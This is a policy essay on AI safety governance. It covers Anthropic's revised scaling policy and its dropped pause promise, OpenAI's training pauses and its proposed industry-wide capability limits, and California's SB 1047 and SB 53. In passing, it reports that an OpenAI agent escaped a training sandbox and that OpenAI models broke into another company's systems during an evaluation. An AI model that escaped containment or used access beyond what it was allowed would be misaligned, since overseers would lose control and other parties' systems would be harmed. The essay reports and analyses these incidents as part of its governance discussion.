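The new policy relieves the pressure to conclude that a threshold hasn't been met, because it removes most of the consequences of meeting one. This wasn't enough in August, when the public Risk Report made a close call on the AI research threshold look clear. It may have helped in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold. Anthropic could now even have an incentive to announce this, because investors may like to hear that AI is speeding up a company's research.

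Anthropic could instead have kept the consequences of crossing a threshold and let someone with no stake in the answer judge whether it had been crossed. Karnofsky is wary of this because an outside reviewer would see company secrets and speak with great authority, and the company could not easily rebut an unfair verdict in public. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviews. He concedes that the policy should ideally require outside review at a lower threshold than it does. METR's studies at Anthropic that autumn show that these difficulties are manageable, although Anthropic redacted much of what METR found.

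### The grey zone and the lone pause

Even an honest finding may not persuade anyone. In 2023 METR imagined that if a company kept going because its rivals would not stop, it would tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. This assumed that the danger would become plain at some recognisable point. Karnofsky now expects companies to spend a long time unable to show that the risk is either low or high. Anthropic had been in that position with Claude Opus 4 for nine months when he wrote.

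He thinks a company that paused alone in the grey zone would look deluded. Rivals just behind it would see an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, and a company that stopped would soon lose its lead. He thinks a lone pause could still be right in some circumstances, and has a private document about them, but he cannot define them well enough to make a promise.

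Williams and Freund give more weight to a pause as a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, which might have pushed others to act. They think a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. However, they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

OpenAI then slowed its AI training in August, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. That month, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Some press coverage was skeptical, including *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

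These pauses show that a leading company can temporarily stop some of its work and stay in business. They are weaker evidence against Karnofsky than they seem, because OpenAI was not in the grey zone. Its models had broken into another company's systems, which is much easier to explain to the public than an ambiguous test score. OpenAI also says the September pause had a "real competitive cost", which suggests that its rivals did not stop too. No company has yet paused for a year or more based on uncertain evidence, as Anthropic's old policy might have required.

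### People who had relied on the promise

Oli's main complaint is about trust. Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it was later tempted to act otherwise. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had insisted that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. He replied under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been describing the text at the time, and that he had always said such policies depended on governments turning them into regulation. Oli compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

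Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its policy was a binding promise, though the text always allowed revisions. He says the company cannot revise the policy whenever it likes, noting that this revision took him about a year. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that a looser commitment is worse.

That attitude makes sense for test methods, which go out of date, but much less sense for a promise to pause. Such a promise is meant to hold when the company would rather not keep it, and by then the company will usually see the merits of pausing differently.

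Williams and Freund mildly favour the change. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, or kept it and then used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly. But they also think that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic is obliged by its own logic to campaign harder for regulation than it has.

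The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, takes a much harsher view. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them again. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a general retreat. This fits both the newsletter's prediction and Williams and Freund's worry that others would use Anthropic's change as an excuse, but it does not show that Anthropic caused the retreat.

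On November 18, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. The Center's case includes the dropped commitment to pause, according to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026).

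The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges is unfair for the February change, which Anthropic announced and Karnofsky defended at length. The charge that Anthropic is racing is harder to answer. Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful companies stop, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a good reason not to stop alone, but any company in a race can convince itself that it is one of the careful ones.

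Some critics are concerned with what Anthropic's policy covers rather than with the pause. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, says the policy has from the start neglected the harm that today's chatbots do.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic's argument depends on whether a company should answer for absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is all the risk a model poses, while marginal risk is only what the model adds to the risk from other available models.

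Suppose one unprotected model creates a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000, and each further one adds only 0.1 in 1,000 because an attacker needs just one. With five such models on the market, the chance is 1.4 in 1,000. Each company can truthfully say that protecting its own model would reduce this by only 0.1. Those five reductions add up to 0.5. The remaining 0.9 doesn't count as any company's marginal risk, but the companies would remove it too if they all protected their models.

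The reasoning works best for misuse, where an attacker can switch to whichever model is least protected. It is much weaker for models that cause harm on their own, because the fact that a rival's model might escape its developer's control does not make it any safer for a second model to escape. The reasoning also depends on rivals' behaviour staying fixed. If rivals loosen their safeguards in response, the marginal risk is higher than it first appeared.

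Several companies have nevertheless written clauses that let them relax their safeguards when rivals are less careful:

| Policy | What a rival has to do | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scale so recklessly that catastrophe is probably imminent | Loosen its restrictions, in an "extreme emergency" |
| Anthropic, from its second version until February 2026 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate |
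| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its requirements, if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk |

Anthropic's original clause, which Williams and Freund trace through a footnote, was meant for something close to a war. The second version covered ordinary competition, which made the promise to pause conditional. OpenAI's clause is more demanding in one respect, because it requires OpenAI to remain more careful than the rival whose carelessness it cites. If that rival is very careless, though, OpenAI could meet this requirement and still be unsafe.

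Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. Under Version 3, it begins with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if rivals match them or it has a clear lead. In return, it must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk while the industry's overall risk is high, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the marginal-risk argument plays a major role.

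### What Anthropic still promises about competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then at least match their safeguards before continuing. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any single safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs about the same, though it does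 not promise to delay in order to do so.

Under both promises, Anthropic may continue when it is in doubt. It usually cannot know how capable its rivals' unreleased models are, so it will seldom have clear evidence that no rival is close behind. One secretive or careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic's 2025 rule for biological weapons did the opposite, requiring safeguards when there was doubt about a model.

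The November announcement shows how little the promises may require. Anthropic expects its future models to accelerate research dramatically, so it could soon have a highly capable model. Even then, it would have to delay only if it also had clear evidence about everyone else. Karnofsky calls this part of the policy a signal of intentions, with small benefits and small drawbacks. A revision in April added that Anthropic might pause in other cases too. The company now says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision in its own hands.

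### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

If no company will stop alone, companies could agree to stop together. OpenAI moved towards this in autumn 2026. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards, common measurements and shared incident reporting. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI, followed on November 30 and proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

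*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a developer must show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. This is an if-then commitment for a whole industry. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

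OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model can predict the next word in a text. The company considers this the nearest thing it has to an IQ score for models. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better.

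Perplexity is easy to calculate and changes smoothly, so companies could predict when their models would reach a limit. But they would have to use the same text, count words the same way and make sure no model had seen the text in training. Like a compute threshold, perplexity is also an indirect measure of capability. It mostly reflects the early stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, so later training and better tools can make the model far more dangerous without improving its score.

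OpenAI would therefore use it alongside other tests. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that a score can show when a model needs closer scrutiny, but reviewers would still need a way to decide whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Those details would make a shared limit stronger than Anthropic's list of recommendations.

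### A standards body and the antitrust question

An organisation to do the checking may soon exist. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a similar arrangement, in which independent bodies review safety arguments voluntarily until governments take over. But a body that the three companies control would not be very independent. Mistral, a French company that releases its models' weights, warned Axios in July about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

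The companies also have to comply with US antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint decision to delay new models could look like an agreement to limit output, and a concern for safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

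Shared technical standards are usually easier to defend, because they can help customers and leave each company to decide what to sell. But companies can abuse them. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. The Court refused them immunity from antitrust liability. An AI standards body would run a similar risk if its founders wrote rules that only they could afford to follow, or that excluded open models.

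A common test for dangerous abilities therefore probably carries less legal risk than an agreement on when to stop training, although such an agreement would do more to slow a race. Companies can avoid an agreement if each publishes its evidence and decides for itself whether to match the others. Anthropic's promises about competitors work this way, and those promises will have little effect until its rivals publish enough for Anthropic to judge how safe the rivals are.

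## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over acting before harm

Competing AI companies might break antitrust law by agreeing on when to stop development, but a legislature can require the same precautions from all of them. California's legislature tried to do this in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. At the time, no American law required developers to test their models for catastrophic risks. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February. Both houses passed it by large majorities, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

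Victims of a careless company could already sue it after a disaster. Supporters of SB 1047 also wanted the state to be able to act before anyone was hurt if a company's precautions looked inadequate. Anthropic called this power "pre-harm enforcement" and objected to much of it.

### Which models and harms the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered versions of such models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported in August 2024 that no existing model had reached the $100 million mark.

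The bill covered a new model only if its training met both a computing threshold and a cost threshold. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, the computing threshold of 10^26 operations matched the cost threshold of $100 million exactly. If the price halved, the same training would cost $50 million, and a developer could use twice as much computing before the bill applied. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar amount, which rose only with inflation. The cost threshold protected small companies, but it would have exempted increasingly capable models as computing got cheaper.

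The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
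- other harms of comparable severity.

The $500 million figure is hundreds of times lower than the damage in the companies' own definitions of catastrophe. But the model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count. This is roughly the idea of uplift in legal language. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, gives the example of a model that pieces together obscure virology papers to help someone make a weapon. The papers may be public, but few people could combine them, so the harm would still count.

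### What developers would have had to do

The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse and to be able to shut down the training and every copy under the developer's control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, like the safety frameworks companies had already adopted voluntarily. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, including those that modifying the model might make possible, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for public safety and trade secrets, and show the full text to the state's attorney general on request.

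Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also had to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. Reasonable care, the ordinary legal standard for negligence, is the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

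That ban also covered a company's own use of a model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. The exception for evaluation looks less safe now than it did in 2024, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Developers would still have had to secure the model during evaluations and report serious safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

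SB 1047 would have required an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026. A senior executive would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Companies running computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model. At full speed, a cluster of that size would complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

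The attorney general could seek a civil penalty from a developer if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million, both small compared with $500 million in damage. The attorney general could also seek damages and, before anyone was hurt, ask a court for an injunction ordering the developer to do something or stop doing it.

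### How the role of capability evidence changed

The first draft gave much more weight to what a model could do. The February version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform similarly on common benchmarks. A developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications.

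This put the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's rule for biological weapons did in 2025. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it, so a developer could not rely on weak elicitation.

Before training, when there was no model to test, the developer had to consider whether it could determine that the model would lack hazardous capabilities. It could do so if it expected the model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that clearly lacked those capabilities or already had a determination. A company training the most capable model yet could not use this comparison, so it had to train with safeguards and then test the model. If the model passed, the finding could also cover weaker models.

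In April the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A developer that made a good-faith mistake would not be in violation if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied with the other rules.

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint of a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer had to test a model to qualify for the exemption but had to qualify before training it. The complaint was overstated, since the April text let a developer train without the exemption if it took the required precautions. But it was odd to ask for a safety finding about a model that didn't exist yet.

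The committee also had a more fundamental objection to completely exempting some models above the computing threshold. It thought the bill assumed that all such models were inherently risky, so the exemption made little sense. Yet the committee was not very confident in the threshold itself, which was 10^26 operations. The most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of that amount. The committee thought models of that size might one day prove dangerous, or that models at the threshold might prove harmless, so it wanted a state agency to be able to update the figure.

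The amount of computing used was an even worse guide to the effects of fine-tuning. The committee cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for the training of GPT-4, while OpenAI said that a model's behavior began to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. If both figures are right, someone can noticeably change a model with about one 65-millionth of its original training data. The bill would have left the original developer with some responsibility for a modified model until someone else used nearly a third of 10^26 operations to modify it.

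| Version | Models covered | Role of capability evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Could exempt a model from most duties, if the developer could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability |
| April | Much the same | The same, but the developer could choose whether to seek the exemption |
| June, as the committee proposed | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, with a separate fine-tuning test | No exemption. Tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk |
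| Final | The same, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | Tests had to take reasonable care to assess the risk, and helped determine which safeguards were appropriate |

In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, though they still had to record them before release. A company with good evidence that its model was harmless would still have needed a protocol, an auditor and a way to shut the model down. But it could have used much weaker safeguards, because taking reasonable care against a tiny risk doesn't require much.

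### Anthropic's argument for deterrence

In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if legislators made substantial changes. It agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and that they should have to publish protocols and be honest about them. It objected to the state deciding what the protocols should contain and suing companies for falling short before any harm had occurred.

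Anthropic argued that nobody knew enough to write such rules. Its own policy was less than a year old. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months on it and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. It said a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong precautions. Anthropic wanted the bill to let companies work out how to prevent catastrophes, and to concentrate on those that actually caused one.

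Under its proposal, the state could act before harm only if a company failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

Suppose a terrorist attacks a power grid with necessary help from a model, and the victims sue its developer. The terrorist got that help because the developer, unlike others, had not tested whether users could get past its safeguards. The victims would have a good argument that the developer had been careless. Developers who foresee such a lawsuit have a reason to run the test now, without the state having to specify it.

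Anthropic argued that AI developers should have to investigate how people might use their models to cause a catastrophe and take reasonable steps to prevent it. It accepted that a court would not hold a laptop maker responsible for an attack planned on one of its laptops, but argued that AI developers are different because they can train a model to refuse.

This approach relies on companies setting a decent standard for one another, because a poor protocol looks normal if every protocol is poor. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the published frameworks suggest this is a real danger. The final bill partly addressed it by making comparison with similar developers only one of four factors, none of them conclusive, so a court could still have decided that the whole industry was careless.

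It is also unclear how much the proposal would have added to existing law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes that California already held people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, argue that AI developers already had this duty and that the bill mostly clarified how to meet it. They think its larger change was to let California impose costs on companies that refused to test advanced models, or get a court order against them. Anthropic wanted to remove much of that power. The rest would have been useful mainly for making companies publish their protocols and tell the truth about them.

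### The August amendments

Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's requests on August 15, though he kept several of the provisions it disliked:

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Sharply limit pre-harm enforcement | Allowed civil penalties against developers mainly for harm or imminent risk, but kept injunctions for other violations |
| Make the quality of a protocol relevant to reasonable care | Did so |
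| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Did so, but gave its main duties to an existing state agency |
| Remove references to perjury | Did so |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Did so |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the limit at 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers only on matters related to the protocol | Kept broader protection, with simpler rules for contractors |

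On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version the company had wanted. Anthropic believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

Anthropic's main remaining worry was that the audits could bring back enforcement before harm occurred. The state agency could issue only nonbinding guidance on protocols, but its rules for auditors would be binding. Auditors would check whether a company had complied with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care. They could therefore decide what reasonable care meant before any court did, though a company would not have to follow their recommendations. Anthropic also thought the attorney general could overuse injunctions. It still disliked the reporting deadline, the checks on cloud customers and the breadth of the whistleblower rules.

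Anthropic's letter said that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that detailed rules might start to make sense in as little as two to three. If both forecasts were right, serious misuse could become possible before detailed rules made sense. Anthropic's answer was adaptable regulation, which would require companies to have a safety process and give them reasons to make it effective, without dictating its contents. By August the bill was fairly close to this approach.

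### When the damage is more than a company can pay

Deterrence works poorly when a disaster would cost more than the company responsible is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and removes a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. It prevents an average loss of $100 million a year, ten times its cost. But a company worth $8 billion can lose at most $8 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $8 million a year on average. A company that considers only its own money will not pay for it.

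The threat of a lawsuit could in principle make this company take the right precautions against a disaster costing $8 billion or less. Deterrence therefore suits the lower end of the bill's range, which starts at $500 million, much better than a pandemic. Even there, victims would have to prove that the model contributed to the harm, and the company might expect them to fail.

A law could require developers to carry insurance for damages larger than they could pay themselves. Anthropic mentioned regulation of insurance as one possible incentive in its August letter. Insurers would have a reason to check a developer's precautions before any harm occurred, but they would have little data for setting prices, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt them too. Smaller disasters might also teach companies to be careful before a very large one happened, but the very large one could come first.

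This is the best argument for letting the state act before harm, and Anthropic doesn't really answer it in its letters. The argument works only if officials can recognise inadequate precautions, which Anthropic had good reason to doubt in 2024. But some failures are easy to recognise, such as a company running no test for biological weapons, even if officials don't know which test is best.

### The case for the bill

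Supporters argued that the bill would require little more of companies than they had already promised. Sixteen companies had agreed in Seoul that May to publish safety frameworks. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener objected that such commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". A law would also apply to companies that had made no commitments.

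Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation". He thought it intruded little because it let developers choose their own designs and tests. He was particularly concerned that open models could do irreversible harm, and he thought a ban on illegal use in their terms of service would not help much. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with Bengio, called the bill a "very sensible approach" and wanted legislation "with real teeth".

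Wiener also rejected the complaint that the harms were science fiction. He told KQED that people were already trying to do things like shut down power grids, and that the question was whether AI should make it easier for them. His argument shows that some people intend such harm, but not how much a model would help them, so the bill's requirement to test was easier to defend than any particular estimate of the danger.

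Most legislators found these arguments persuasive. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Senator Scott Wiener's office reports that the Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1.

### The case against it

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Kohler reports that they argued it would slow innovation by regulating how companies develop models instead of regulating harmful uses. OpenAI added that risks such as biological weapons were a national security matter for the federal government. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and investor, likewise argued that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said in a letter to Wiener that the bill would put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the way of a competitive industry.

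Regulating how models are used works well when the user is an identifiable business, such as a bank deciding who gets a loan. It is a weak defence against terrorists, who are already breaking laws that carry severe penalties. The developer may be the only party that could stop them and also has something to lose in court.

Other opponents doubted the science behind the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, thought the bill imposed premature requirements and neglected demonstrable harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems". Meta complained in a letter, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the bill relied on "standards that do not exist".

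Developers of open models had the most to fear from SB 1047. Early drafts defined a full shutdown so broadly that these developers worried they would have to build a kill switch into models they gave away. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that other developers would not build on a model that might stop working. She thought universities would suffer most, because they depend on models that others release. Kohler notes that Li was also reportedly developing an AI company.

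The June and August amendments removed much of this problem. The final bill's shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled, and no university was likely to spend $100 million on training a model. But opponents still had reason to fear that companies would stop releasing open models. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models would not enable a critical harm, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. If a covered model had a dangerous ability, its developer might have had no lawful way to publish the weights.

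Bengio would probably consider that a good result. Amendments could not settle the disagreement because it was about whether anyone should irreversibly release a dangerous model, and how sure they must be that a model is safe before releasing it.

### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He wanted safety protocols and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors, and he accepted that California might have to act without the federal government. He vetoed the bill because he objected to how it chose its targets and to the evidence behind it.

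Governor Gavin Newsom argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, for example in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted a solution based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

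Wiener replied that Newsom was saying the bill both went too far and didn't go far enough. This is a little unfair, because if computing power is a poor guide to danger, the bill would have done both, burdening some harmless large models and missing some dangerous small ones. The blogger thezvi makes a better argument in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, which is that the bill would mainly have made companies that spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow a safety protocol, and Newsom had just said that the state must adopt safety protocols.

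The objection about where people use a model is the weakest. Context matters a lot when a hospital or an employer uses AI to make decisions about people, but much less for a biological weapon, where the danger may come from an ordinary chatbot answering questions for someone at home. Large models also perform basic functions such as summarising emails, but the bill's test was whether the model could help cause a critical harm, and it did not regulate those functions separately.

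The demand for evidence is harder to judge because Newsom did not say what the analysis would have to show. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he asked Li and other experts to produce that analysis, and the group he convened after the veto took on the work. More research was sensible, but some of the best evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from companies' own tests. The bill would have required companies to run those tests, record them and undergo an independent audit, so vetoing it also delayed some of the evidence he wanted.

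### Would a capability trigger have met his objections?

Newsom described a choice between regulating models by how much money and computing went into developing them and regulating them by their actual risks. He seems to have been asking for a capability trigger, since it would cover a small model that could help make a weapon and leave out a large one that could not.

Somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous. A law covering dangerous models of any size would therefore make every developer run at least some tests, including the universities and small companies that many of the bill's opponents most wanted to protect. The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger, but it is an easy way to decide who must test for danger. The final bill used it for that purpose, then required covered developers to choose safeguards that fitted the risk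 they found. The choice Newsom described between regulating by size and regulating by risk was therefore partly a false one.

The February draft came closer to what he wanted, because it covered models with similar performance and exempted those without hazardous capabilities. But it would have caused trouble in ambiguous cases such as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could probably not have made a positive safety determination for that model, so it would have had to meet the full set of duties, even though the model was probably below the company's threshold for biological weapons. A regulator who required proof of a hazardous capability would not have imposed those duties.

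A better bill might have kept a size trigger for most developers and added a narrow duty for small, specialised models, such as those designed to work with the genes of dangerous viruses. That would have dealt with Newsom's strongest objection with few drawbacks. It would not have satisfied his wish to consider where people use a model, because a model's capabilities are the same wherever they use it. It would not have supplied a trajectory analysis either, although a trigger based on test results depends much less on forecasts.

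### Which predictions came true

Anthropic's forecast of serious dangers within one to three years has held up well on capabilities. By late 2026 the company believed one of its models could help people with basic training make a known weapon, and OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical for cyberattacks. In a later press release, Senator Scott Wiener's office cited the companies' reports of "concerning capability jumps" in several risk areas.

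The catastrophes have not happened, and nobody is known to have caused mass casualties with a model. Opponents who called the harms hypothetical in 2024 were right about the models of that time, but wrong if they meant that the dangerous abilities were too distant to prepare for.

Wiener's warning about voluntary commitments was partly right. Companies kept the right to change their commitments, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Eight of the twenty companies that had promised safety frameworks were late in publishing them. But Anthropic also built expensive filters, and OpenAI paused some of its training, though no law of this kind required them to.

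Opponents were right that the science was immature. If the bill had become law, auditors would have started work in January 2026 with no standard method for checking whether a company's safety decisions were sound. Anthropic's description of safety protocols as "wet clay" looks accurate, since it has rewritten its own policy many times. Immature science is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against SB 1047, which would have let companies revise their protocols as long as they published the changes.

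Newsom's prediction about small models remains mostly untested. Better training methods make any fixed number of operations a less reliable threshold, but the models that led Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards were among the most capable general models available, and both companies could easily spend $100 million on training. A size trigger would probably have covered those models.

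SB 1047's opponents mainly predicted that it would drive away investment and discourage open models. The veto also meant that this prediction was never tested.

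## Laws and proposals after the veto

Newsom had asked for better evidence before California regulated AI, and the experts he convened after the veto reported in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would decide how to manage their risks and the state would require them to disclose enough for others to check. The three experts who led the work included Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that SB 1047 would hurt universities and open models.

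The experts also considered what should trigger regulation. Of the triggers based on cost, they found computing power the most attractive, though best combined with other measures. They thought triggers based on risk evaluations were promising but had practical problems. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it used size to decide which models to regulate, and his experts did not have a replacement criterion ready.

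Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, largely on their recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a small and specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed. A start-up with little revenue could train a very capable model without having to publish a safety framework.

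A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The law does not set any of these thresholds. The framework must also cover outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights, internal governance and the risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

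The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law does not specify numerically how likely the incident must be, so companies can still avoid stating how much risk they accept.

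Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also regularly send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

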